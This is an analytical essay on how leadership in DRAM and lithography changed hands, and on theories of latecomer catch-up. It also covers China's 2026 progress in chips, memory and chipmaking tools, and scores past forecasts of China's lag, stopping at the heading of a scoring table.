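In DRAM, product generations set the pace at which American firms lost dominance to Japanese firms. Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* lists the peak share each side reached in each generation. The Japanese peak rose from 5% for the 1K chip to 17% for the 4K, 41% for the 16K and 71% for the 64K, while the American peak fell from 95% to 83%, 59% and 29%. The ratio of Japanese to American share therefore multiplied by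 about 3.5 with each generation, from 0.05 to 0.2, 0.7 and 2.4. A new generation arrived roughly every three years, and buyers could then reconsider their suppliers. Challengers in lithography had fewer such openings, because a fundamentally new type of machine came along only about once a decade. This may be one reason why ASML took so much longer to become dominant than the Japanese DRAM makers did.

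Market share can also fall much further than manufacturing ability. A US government study cited by Langlois and Steinmueller found that American chipmakers raised their yields from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, while Japanese yields rose from 75% to 93%. American firms narrowed the gap, yet never had more than 2% of the 4M DRAM market.

### What catch-up theory predicts

Lee and Malerba compare memory chips with mobile phones, cameras, steel, regional jets and wine. In their account, a latecomer usually enters an industry on low costs, follows the leader's technical path and narrows the gap for years without closing it. To pull ahead, it needs a "window of opportunity". A window can open when a new technology makes the leader's experience less valuable, when demand changes (such as a new group of customers or a slump in which equipment is cheap), or when government policy changes. The latecomer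 takes the lead if it uses the window and the leader responds badly.

Japanese DRAM makers had an unplanned opening of this kind. In the early 1970s, nearly half the chips sold in Japan went into desktop calculators, according to Langlois and Steinmueller. Low power consumption was valuable in calculators and other consumer products, so Japanese firms learned to make CMOS, a low-power type of circuit. American firms preferred NMOS, which was cheaper at first. By 1983–84 CMOS was cheaper, and almost every application moved to it, making much of what American engineers had learned about NMOS obsolete.

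Choosing NMOS was reasonable when the Americans did it. Lee and Malerba accept that new technologies often start out more expensive and less reliable, so a leader's mistake may be visible only afterwards. This makes their theory better at explaining the past than at forecasting. After a leader has fallen, a historian can nearly always find an opening and a slow response, but at the time nobody knows which of several new technologies will matter.

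*Leapfrogging*, an economic theory paper, turns the same reasoning into a model. A leading country has so much experience with the old technology that a new one does not look like an improvement. A lagging country has less experience to give up and can use its lower wages to break into the market with the new technology. If the new technology proves more productive, the lagging country takes the lead.

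*Leadership Cycles* models a different cause of lost dominance. New leaders do much of an industry's research, but their incentive to invest weakens as their innovations accumulate. Eventually they stop investing, and a newcomer overtakes them.

*A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* (Landini, Lee and Malerba, 2017) tested the idea of windows in a computer simulation based on mobile phones and semiconductors. The lead tended to change hands when the new technology was disruptive, the leader was slow to leave the old one, and the latecomer learned quickly. The leader stayed in front when it was less attached to the old technology, and when the technological change was smaller, the latecomer gained some market share and then fell back. The simulation shows that these causes are enough to produce the historical patterns, but the researchers designed it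 around those histories, so it is not independent evidence that they caused the real changes in leadership.

Shin starts from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's theory of how Germany and Russia caught up with Britain. Gerschenkron argued that latecomers did best in heavy industries such as steel, where they could build larger and more modern plants than the leader's, financed by banks or the state. Latecomers were much slower with machine tools, which required special skills. Steelmakers could use a new plant for decades, but DRAM makers had to re-equip for each generation of chips, so a latecomer in DRAM had to keep investing.

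If Gerschenkron's pattern still holds, a latecomer with plenty of capital should master running chip factories before it masters building the machines inside them. Korea fits this well. By 1989 it was a major DRAM producer but imported almost all its equipment.

The theories disagree about a leader that keeps investing:

- Lee and Malerba expect it to stay in front if it invests in the right technology. Motorola kept spending heavily on analogue mobile phones after digital ones had arrived, and lost to Nokia in 1998.
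- *Leapfrogging* implies that further investment in the old technology offers little protection, because the danger comes from a method that still looks inferior.
- *Leadership Cycles* implies that a leader with a long run of successes will not keep investing for long.
- Shin expects its advantage to grow, at least in memory chips.

Shin's evidence is that memory chips became less of a commodity. DRAM makers had to meet about 10 technical standards in the early 1990s, but about 330 for DDR2, a later type of DRAM. The leading firm could influence those standards and prepare for them earlier than its rivals. Samsung also used old DRAM lines to make flash memory, so its expensive equipment earned money for longer. From 1993 to 2003 its chip division invested 26% of its revenue in plant and equipment, slightly more than the industry average of 23%, but it far outspent its Japanese rivals in DRAM.

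Korea still leads in memory chips but now faces a Chinese challenger, CXMT. Asia News Network's *Korea’s memory fortress under pressure as China advances* finds that the gap is widest in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used with AI processors. Making these stacks requires precise assembly, good heat control and close cooperation with customers, so a rival can't catch up simply by building a larger plant.

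ASML is a poor fit for *Leadership Cycles*, because it spent about 14% of its sales on research in 2025 after more than two decades as the largest lithography company. It is more like the Japanese camera makers, including Nikon and Canon, which kept their lead when single-lens reflex cameras went digital because most of the technology carried over from film cameras. Similarly, most of the machine stayed the same when ASML moved from dry to immersion scanners. EUV changed much more, but ASML developed it. On Lee and Malerba's theory, ASML would be most at risk from a new way of printing chips that it neglected.

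### The leads that lasted

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Dallas, told the Senate that the United States rarely has a monopoly over a commercial technology and could rarely keep one for long. The four handovers seem to support him. Measured from one change of leader to the next, the lost leads lasted 11, 11, 7 and 16 years, an average of about 11. Lee and Malerba's dates for other industries give similar figures: 14 years for Nokia in mobile phones, 10 for Bombardier in regional jets and 18 for Japan in steel.

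But people study these cases because the leader lost. In DRAM and lithography, the current leads have already lasted longer than any of the lost ones. By 2026 the largest DRAM maker had been a Korean company for 34 years: Samsung, apart from a spell in 2025 when SK Hynix overtook it. ASML had led in lithography for about 25 years. An average of finished leads leaves both out. A simple correction is to divide all the years of leadership by the number of losses:

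(11 + 11 + 7 + 16 + 34 + 25) / 4 = 26 years

This assumes that a leader is equally likely to lose its position in every year, which is doubtful, and four losses are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, counting the two survivors more than doubles the expected length of a lead.

Other parts of the industry have long-lived leaders too:

- **Microprocessors.** Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971 and still led the market in 2015, when Shin was writing. The second-largest producer, AMD, was also American.
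- **Chip-design software.** The American companies Synopsys, founded in 1986, and Cadence, formed in 1988, have been among the leaders since about 1990. The third large supplier, Mentor Graphics, was American until Siemens bought it in 2017.
- **Photoresists.** Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo have led in advanced resists since the 1990s. IBM had done much of the early work on resists for deep-ultraviolet light, so the Japanese firms began as followers.
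- **Lithography optics.** Zeiss made the lenses for GCA's steppers in the late 1970s and has supplied the mirrors for every ASML EUV machine since the first prototypes of 2006. Its lead was not continuous, because Nikon and Canon had the better lenses until the mid-1990s.

The estimated lifespan rises to more than 50 years if the calculation includes microprocessors, design software and photoresists, where leadership has lasted about 44, 35 and 30 years and has not been lost. Including any other surviving lead on the list would raise it further. There is therefore no single typical lifespan for a chokepoint in the historical record, because the result depends so heavily on which leads are counted.

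In Shin's account, leads have been easier to keep in chips that depend more on design. DRAM is the most capital-intensive kind of chip and the least dependent on design, so a follower with enough money and a good yield could win customers. Microprocessors and custom chips depend more on design, and American firms have kept their lead there, partly by having foundries make their custom chips. Shin counts only two changes of leadership in more than five decades of chipmaking, both in memory, and calls successful catch-up "more an exception than a rule".

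That explanation does not cover lithography, where the lead changed hands twice even though the machines require the special skills that Gerschenkron thought latecomers lacked. But neither Nikon nor ASML had to learn precision engineering from scratch, because Nikon was an experienced lens maker and ASML inherited more than a decade of Philips' research.

The difficulty of switching suppliers also protects some leaders. A fab that changes its resist has to test and adjust its process again. Design software has to match each foundry's process, and Dallas notes that software companies and foundries cooperate closely even when neither is the other's customer. A challenger would need the foundries' help as well as good software.

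Some leads may also have lasted because nobody tried very hard to end them. The photoresist market is small compared with the chip market, and chipmakers could buy good resists from Japan, so a company had little reason to spend years developing a substitute. An embargo gives a government that reason. A supplier's long lead in a small market may therefore be weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined state.

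### What open trade did for the followers

All four followers could buy what they needed from abroad, sell to foreign customers and learn from demanding users. AT&T, whose laboratories invented the transistor, had shared it just as openly, licensing the patents widely and inviting other companies to visit and learn how to make it. Langlois and Steinmueller explain that AT&T expected to gain more from other firms' improvements than from keeping the invention to itself.

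China has had much of this access in chipmaking, but not in advanced lithography. It can't buy an EUV machine to study and use, and many of the best component suppliers are off limits. A Chinese toolmaker also can't expect to test its scanner in TSMC's or Samsung's leading fabs. It can work with SMIC, which would be an eager customer. But SMIC has never run an EUV production line, so it could not easily tell whether a bad result came from the scanner, the mask or the resist. Applying the old intervals unchanged to Chinese lithography will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

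But two differences favor China. Its fabs can't import EUV machines, so they might accept a much worse local one. China also doesn't need parity in world sales, which took the followers in the table up to ten more years after their first comparable product. The column for that first product is therefore the most relevant to a policy of denial. Its intervals are 3 to 10 years, but those followers had open trade, so the range is more likely to be a lower limit for China than a central estimate. The Soviet bloc's experience doesn't have that bias, but central planning also slowed its chipmakers.

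## What has China replicated so far?

By late 2026 Chinese companies were selling large numbers of phone processors, DRAM chips and flash memory chips, nearly all made on production lines that relied on foreign machines. China's chipmaking tools were much further behind than its chips. Chinese etching and cleaning tools were in use in the country's fabs, but the first Chinese immersion DUV scanners were still under test, and China's one known complete EUV machine was not known to have made a working chip.

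### SMIC's third 7 nm process

China's most advanced chipmaking process is SMIC's N+3, which is used to make the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones of late 2025. SMIC publishes almost nothing about it, so the best evidence comes from firms that buy the phones, slice up the chips and measure them under an electron microscope. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) calculates a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and gives 108 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. TSMC began volume production of N6 at the end of 2020, so SMIC reached that density about five years later.

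SMIC prints N+3 entirely on immersion DUV scanners imported from ASML, while TSMC uses some EUV for N6. The thinnest structures in N+3's transistors are 32 nm apart, closer than a single DUV exposure can print. Ahmad and Wagner infer that the scanner prints lines 128 nm apart. The fab coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two narrower ones. A second round turns those two into four. SMIC also uses two rounds for its finest wiring, while TSMC's N6 needs only one.

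Each extra round moves some of the work from the scanner to deposition and etching machines, which Chinese companies are better at making.

SMIC compares less well on measures other than density. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. Huawei's Kirin 9000, which TSMC made at 5 nm in 2020, therefore used a better process than the Kirin 9030, which Huawei launched five years later. Apple's M1, another 5 nm chip from 2020, has a main core 57% faster than the Kirin 9030's at about the same power, though part of that difference comes from Apple's design.

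In September 2026 Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two layers of logic. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, gives Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the previous chip. Huawei evidently counts differently from Ahmad and Wagner, who found a far lower density in the previous chip. A full second layer would double the density even if no transistor shrank, so a rise of about 54% isn't evidence of a finer process.

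Huawei also had to replace American design software, which US sanctions stop it from buying. It has designed several phone chips with Chinese tools, so the tools have reached the working-chips milestone, but they do not yet match everything that Synopsys and Cadence offer.

### How many of the chips work

Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). If that is roughly right, SMIC can make phone processors in high volume, whatever they cost. AI processors are harder to make because they are much larger.

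Industry insiders put SMIC's yield on AI processors at about 40%. For Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five fail to meet their specifications. The two figures may be compatible. Suppose that the 40% applies to a chip of 400 square millimetres. The yield formula then implies 0.23 fatal defects per square centimetre, and the same process would give these yields:

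- Kirin 9030 phone processor, 140 mm²: 73%
- AI chip, 400 mm²: 40%
- AI chip, 665 mm²: 22%

Huawei seems to have drawn the same conclusion about size. Its best AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two chips of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two of about 400, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. It adds that TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's chips, so Huawei's sales in 2025 overstate what SMIC could produce. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 works for phones but is not commercially viable for the large chips in data centres.

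Estimates of volume differ by a factor of two or more. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the teardown, estimates SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* relays a February 2026 report, based on unnamed sources, that China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month. Some of the difference could be idle capacity, since the SemiAnalysis figures are for capacity and the February figure is for output.

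Even the lower figure would be enough to make many AI processors. A wafer has room for about 140 chips of 400 square millimetres, of which 56 would work at a 40% yield. If half of 20,000 wafers went to the Ascend 950, Huawei would get enough chips for about 280,000 processors a month. It would also need advanced memory for each processor.

SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company with a 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner say that the government made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts that Hua Hong will make only several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Sanctions on SMIC alone will matter less as other fabs adopt the process, but all of them still need lithography scanners.

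### Memory

DRAM is China's clearest success in chips that must compete on price. Ahmad and Wagner opened the most expensive Mate 80 phones and found CXMT memory in some and Samsung memory in others. The CXMT chips, packaged in November 2025, were about as dense as the 1z generation, which Samsung and Micron began making in 2019. That put CXMT about six years behind. The Samsung chips in another version of the phone were one generation newer.

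Huawei has political reasons to prefer a Chinese supplier, but it would be unlikely to put unreliable memory in its flagship phone. CXMT manufactures memory in high volume, though at a higher cost per bit than the leading firms.

High-bandwidth memory is a weaker point. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware named it, alongside fab capacity, as a major bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. Huawei planned to release a version of the Ascend 950 at the end of 2026 with 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's H200, which reached customers in 2024, has 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes a second. If Huawei delivers, the two chips will have similar memory specifications. These don't show how many memory stacks Chinese firms can make, or whether Huawei is using foreign DRAM that it bought earlier.

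YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, has come closest to the world's best. In late 2022, outside analysts found a YMTC chip with 232 layers of memory cells inside a solid-state drive on sale in China, a few months after Micron announced its own 232-layer chip. YMTC had therefore already passed the 128-layer threshold in the US controls when they took effect that October.

Flash makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers, and then have to etch narrow holes through the whole stack. That makes etching and deposition more important than fine lithography, so the ban on EUV hardly affects flash makers. But YMTC had built its lines with imported etching and deposition tools, so being cut off from those was a more serious threat.

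### Etching, deposition, cleaning and materials

Chinese toolmakers are strongest in the chipmaking steps between exposures. NAURA, the largest, sells machines for etching, deposition and cleaning. AMEC specialises in etching and has reported selling machines for TSMC's 7 nm lines, which would mean that some customers choose its tools even when they have alternatives. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ "trái tim" của cỗ máy EUV* reports that at a trade fair in October 2026, Hwatsing showed a machine for implanting ions, and Piotech presented a method of depositing carbon films for memory and logic chips.

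The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that domestic suppliers have 28% of China's market for wafer-making equipment in 2026, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. China is therefore well short of meeting its own needs, but the share differs widely between tools, and a fab with Chinese machines for most steps still cannot operate without a scanner. The share also depends on what fabs choose to buy. Chinese fabs can still import many foreign tools, and some fabs probably choose them over usable local machines because the foreign ones give a better yield.

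Materials are a less visible weakness. Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for immersion lithography resists, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japanese companies dominate that market, so a Chinese immersion scanner would still depend on Japanese resists.

### SMEE's two decades

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been China's main hope for a lithography industry since 2002. It sells many machines for packaging chips, but it did not deliver the scanner that the government most wanted. Chinese media said SMEE would deliver a 28 nm-class immersion machine by about 2021, and later by the end of 2023. No fab is known to have used one in production.

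In October 2026 Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalled the excitement over an earlier Chinese machine that used a 193 nm laser, but said he had still not heard of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

The machines SMEE sells to chip fabs use older technology. At a Shanghai expo in November 2026, it showed a model of its latest dry machine, which works with 365 or 248 nm light. Even with a numerical aperture of 0.93, a 248 nm machine can only reach a half-pitch of 67 nm according to the resolution formula, compared with 36 nm for an immersion machine.

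Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports SMEE's claim that such machines have processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese fabs and are available over 92% of the time. A scanner exposing 150 wafers an hour with that availability would process about 1.2 million a year, so eight scanners would take roughly a year to process 10 million. That would be real production, but on a small scale. SMEE says that its image quality matches foreign machines but that it is still catching up in throughput and in overlay, the accuracy with which each layer lands on the one below, shortcomings it has little reason to invent when exhibiting its own product.

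SMEE also says that more than 90% of the key components in these systems are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE would still depend on foreign supply if the remaining components include one that only a single foreign firm makes.

### The immersion machines of 2026

Other companies took over the more important work. Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, built a 28 nm-class immersion lithography machine that SMIC began testing in 2025. In July 2026, unnamed sources said that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had taken over the effort and begun production.

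*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) gives the fullest account. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion). It has no website and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. One person familiar with the matter told Potkin that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The news outlet The Information, also citing unnamed people, reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. Some parts reportedly still come from Japan.

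The Information expected the deliveries during 2026, but three days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that fabs were validating them. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

Reports that China is "mass producing" these scanners mean that a factory is building several of the same design, not that fabs are using them for high-volume manufacturing. To qualify a new scanner for production, a fab typically runs the same wafers through it and an established one, then compares line widths, overlay and finally the yield of finished chips. A scanner that sometimes prints excellent patterns can still fail qualification because its lens drifts as it warms up or it stops too often.

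Overlay, the accuracy with which one exposure lines up with another, will probably determine how advanced a chip fabs can make with the machine. SMIC's N+3 process starts with lines spaced 128 nm apart, which a 28 nm-class scanner can easily resolve, so the 28 nm label does not rule out 7 nm chips. But after the fab has multiplied the lines, it has to cut them with further exposures. A cut that lands a few nanometres off can ruin a transistor, so a machine good enough for 28 nm chips might be useless for 7 nm ones.

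China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, and its chipmakers were still buying large numbers of DUV machines. They may be stockpiling in case controls tighten, but they clearly do not yet regard Aishengna's scanner as an adequate substitute. Five machines would also add little to the 340 or more DUV machines they already own.

### The EUV prototype

The Shenzhen EUV machine, which former ASML engineers helped to build, is at a much earlier stage. Unnamed sources told Reuters in December 2025 that the team had finished it early that year and that it filled almost an entire factory floor. It had made EUV light but no working chips, and in July 2026 Potkin still described it as years from production.

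Making the light is an achievement, since that problem took ASML the longest to solve. But the prototype's mirrors are still far behind, and a production machine must also position a moving wafer to within nanometres.

A separate project gives a better idea of Chinese light sources, because its makers have published numbers. Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, exhibited an EUV source in October 2026 with a claimed output of more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares the claimed output with the roughly 10 watts of ASML's demonstration machines in 2007 and the 11 watts of a laser-driven source in 2012. ASML has used 250-watt sources in volume production since 2018.

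If 2% of the light survives the mirrors, a 15-watt source delivers 0.3 watts to the wafer. A wafer that needs 14 joules would then take 47 seconds to expose, compared with about 3 seconds with a 250-watt source. The real difference is probably larger, because Langdao seems to have measured its output at the plasma, while ASML measures it after a mirror has collected the light.

### Lags by product

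Where China has not clearly reached a milestone, the lag in the table is measured up to 2026 and is a minimum. An asterisk marks rows that depend on unnamed sources. These lags measure past progress and do not predict how long the remaining work will take, because a follower can move faster or slower than the leader did.

| Product | China's milestone | Leader's date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
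| Phone processors as dense as TSMC's N6 | Working chips, 2025 | 2020, TSMC | About 5 |
| Large 7 nm AI processors* | Working chips; high-volume manufacturing at a commercial yield doubtful | 2020, TSMC | At least 6 for high volume |
| DRAM of the 1z generation | High-volume manufacturing, 2025 | 2019, Samsung and Micron | About 6 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Own needs not met in late 2025 | No comparable date | Unclear |
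| Flash memory with 232 layers | Working chips, 2022 | 2022, Micron | Under 1 |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning tools | In production use; own needs not met | Varies by tool | No single figure |
| Immersion resists | Own needs not met; under 1% of the market | About 2007, Japanese firms | At least 19 for high volume |
| Dry 248 nm lithography machines | High-volume manufacturing by 2026, according to SMEE | Late 1990s, ASML, Nikon and Canon | Up to about 30 |
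| Immersion DUV scanners* | Prototype, 2025; fab tests unfinished in July 2026 | 2003, ASML | About 22 |
| EUV machines* | Prototype that makes light, 2025 | 2006, ASML | At least 19 |

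## How accurate were past estimates of China's lag?

Estimates of China's lag have been wrong in both directions. China's toolmakers missed planners' target dates for domestic lithography machines by years. Western observers came closer on which chips Chinese fabs could make with imported machines, but many were surprised by how soon those fabs reached 7 nm. Several of the best-known claims can't be scored because the speaker never specified what China would have to do.

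### China's official targets

In September 2015 the Chinese government published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, its plan to replace foreign technology in key industries. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the roadmap's goals for chipmaking equipment. Before 2020, Chinese firms were to supply half of the process equipment for 90–32 nm chips and half of the 90 nm lithography machines. Before 2025, they were to supply 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips and produce immersion DUV lithography machines. They were to produce EUV machines before 2030.

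The lithography goals failed most clearly. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has not sold it commercially, according to AI Futures Project. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

Tiffert, in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, lists an even earlier deadline: a five-year science plan for 2016–2020 called for 28 nm immersion machines. SMIC began testing one in 2025, so the toolmakers were about five years late even if a prototype counts as meeting the deadline. TrendForce (2026) reports that in September 2026 the bank UBS still expected high-volume production to be two to five years away. Planners had good reason to expect delays, because the government had contracted SMEE in 2002 to build a simpler, dry 193 nm machine, and that effort fell so far short that officials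 had to start again in 2008.

Other toolmakers did better, though probably not well enough to meet the targets. CSIS estimates that Chinese firms supplied 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, while Bernstein estimates 15%. Nearly all of what these firms supplied was for older nodes, so they are very unlikely to have reached a 30% share of 20–14 nm equipment a year later.

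Etching may be an exception. The 2016 plan called for 14 nm etching machines, and AMEC has reportedly surpassed that goal by selling machines for TSMC's 7 nm lines. Tiffert, however, writes that the best Chinese etching tools reached only 28 nm. AMEC has a commercial reason to exaggerate, but TSMC could easily contradict a false claim about its own fabs, so Tiffert probably understates what Chinese tools could do.

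Made in China 2025 also set targets for China to produce 40% of the chips it uses by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The research firm IC Insights, whose figures Tiffert reproduces, put the share in 2020 at 15.9%, or 5.9% without foreign-owned fabs in China. The share including those fabs rose by less than two percentage points between 2014 and 2021, when it reached 17%, and IC Insights forecast 19.4% for 2025.

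China makes about 36% of the world's electronics, so many of the chips in the calculation go into products for export. A low share therefore does not show that China lacks the chips its government most needs.

The targets were poor forecasts, but officials may not have expected to meet them. Tiffert describes Chinese chip policy under Xi Jinping as a series of campaigns that mobilised money and treated success as a test of will. An official who wants local governments and companies to invest has a reason to set a target date that is too early.

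### The surprises of 2022 and 2023

In an April 2020 Brookings Institution paper, Khan and Flynn wrote that Chinese firms could not make state-of-the-art chips and that almost all of their capacity was more than a decade behind. Two years later, outside analysts found SMIC's first 7 nm chip, a simple processor for mining cryptocurrency, which Tiffert says surprised the world.

The chip should have been less surprising. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips with immersion DUV machines, and SMIC had the same kind of machines and employed Liang Mong-song, who had worked at TSMC. Observers may have assumed that 7 nm required EUV because the leading fabs had since adopted it, but EUV only made such chips cheaper and easier to produce.

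Khan and Flynn were probably right about China's fab capacity, but their statement was a poor guide to what SMIC would do next. It described nearly all of China's fabs, and one advanced line at SMIC could be far ahead of the rest.

In January 2021, Khan estimated that China was six years behind. If that lag had stayed the same, SMIC would have matched TSMC's 7 nm process in 2024 and its 5 nm process in 2026. SMIC's working 7 nm chips appeared two years early, but by late 2026 it had no process equal to TSMC's 5 nm. SMIC therefore advanced faster than a constant lag would predict while it was learning to use the machines it had, then more slowly once those machines became the limit.

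Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in April 2021 that mainland China's chip manufacturing was more than five years behind his company's. His estimate was close to SMIC's measured lags of four to five years, and it would be closer still if the comparison used high-volume production at a commercial yield.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro was the second shock, in August 2023, because a phone model requires far more chips than a small batch of mining machines. Three weeks after its launch, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a House committee that her department had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Huawei has since claimed to have shipped more than 100 million devices with its own processors. Anyone who took Raimondo's remark as a forecast would have underrated SMIC, though she was describing the evidence at the time, and the sale of one phone model doesn't reveal the yield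 of its chips.

The same question now applies to AI processors. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the conservative Washington think tank AEI, says that China's imported DUV machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026. That is plausible even with SMIC's reported problems. At the lower estimate of China's output, half of the advanced wafers would be enough for about 280,000 Ascend 950 processors a month, which would contain 6.7 million logic chips over a year.

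### What ASML's chief executives predicted

Peter Wennink, who ran ASML until 2024, made statements that seem to differ on whether China could catch up. In April 2021 he said that export controls would push China towards real independence and that in 15 years the Chinese would "do it all by themselves" (Cerulus, *Chipmaker CEO says Washington's anti-China tech blockade is a bad idea*, 2021). In January 2022 he thought it unlikely that China could replicate top lithography technology on its own (Reuters, *ASML still has no licence to ship newest machines to China*, 2022). A year later he said that the laws of physics were the same in China and that pressure would make the country try harder to build rival machines (The Edge Malaysia).

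The 15-year forecast cannot be checked until 2036. The 2022 statement may never be testable, because Wennink's reason was that ASML keeps innovating. If "top" lithography means whatever ASML sells at the time, his statement would still be true even if China mass-produced today's EUV machine in the 2030s.

ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* applies the figure to China's overall chipmaking capabilities. If that is what he meant, the figure matches neither SMIC's densest chips, which lag by about five years, nor China's lithography prototypes, which lag by about 20. The figure may reflect the long-run effect of doing without EUV, but then it is a forecast that doesn't say when China will be that far behind.

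### Crowds, experts and RAND's comparison

In March 2022, the American research institute RAND asked volunteers through its Forecasting Initiative how likely Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was to list a new lithography machine on its website that year (*In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new...*, 2022). Sixty people made 284 forecasts before the question closed that November. Their final combined forecast was a 3% chance, and SMEE did not list one.

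One way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.0009, which is excellent, but the question was easy and SMEE's website was a poor measure of its ability. SMEE had announced the delivery of a new packaging machine the previous September without listing it there. If it had also delivered a 28 nm scanner to a fab in secret, the correct answer would still have been no.

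In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative set a more useful milestone in *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024). The machines had to be produced before 1 January 2026 and be able to process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest immersion model. Machines used only for research, prototype development or demonstration did not count. The volunteers' combined forecast was 37% when forecasting closed at the end of November. They put the chance of Chinese EUV machines by 2030 at 45%, and that question is still open.

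No known evidence about Chinese scanners supports a yes, since the first immersion machines were still in tests in 2026. The crowd's score was therefore about 0.14, only slightly better than a coin toss. The forecast also looks too high given what people knew in 2024. SMEE had not sold any 193 nm machine commercially in the 13 years since its 2011 prototype. If something has not happened in n years, a simple rule puts its chance in the next year at 1/(n + 2), or about 7% here. Huawei's entry and more state money justified a higher figure, but perhaps not one five times as high.

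Even this question, which set a minimum speed, had no standard for overlay or reliability, so a fast scanner that ruined most chips might have met its written criteria.

Ying Yi Dang, the technology fellow who helped develop the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that her team would compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts. The result, RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, compares crowdsourcing with the Delphi method, in which experts typically give estimates, see a summary of the group's reasoning and then revise their answers. According to a ThinkTankWeekly summary (2026), both groups named similar factors, but the expert panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

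The comparison is weak evidence for expert panels because only the 2026 question can have an outcome so far, while the 2030 question is still open. When a single event fails to happen, the group that gave the lower probability scores better, however it reached the number. A panel at 30% would have scored 0.09 and done better than the crowd. Even if 37% was exactly right, the event was more likely not to happen. RAND would need dozens of questions with known answers to find out which method works better.

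Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked seven experts in 2021 when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. "Internationally competitive" is too vague to score their answers with confidence, because a company could win foreign buyers with cheap dry machines, or supply every fab in China with immersion scanners and sell none abroad. China had no internationally competitive maker of advanced scanners by late 2026, so any expert who named an earlier year was wrong, but later dates can't be judged yet.

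The same experts gave a more useful answer about causes, rating technical talent, their top bottleneck, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. Outsiders were also better at judging which tools would be hard to develop than how long they would take. CSET's *China’s Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* singled out photolithography, metrology (measuring patterns on a wafer) and inspection as China's worst weaknesses. For lithography, at least, this has held up well, since Chinese firms are much stronger in etching and cleaning.

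Rumours were much less accurate. A picture of a Chinese machine labelled "EUV" spread on TikTok and X, along with claims that mass production could begin as early as 2026. Heise's *Lithography systems* questioned the rumour at the time. By late 2026, the only known complete Chinese EUV machine had not been shown to make a working chip.

### The estimates scored

In the table, "too slow" means that China did better than the estimate implied, and "too fast" means that it did worse.

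| Who and when | Claim | Milestone | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
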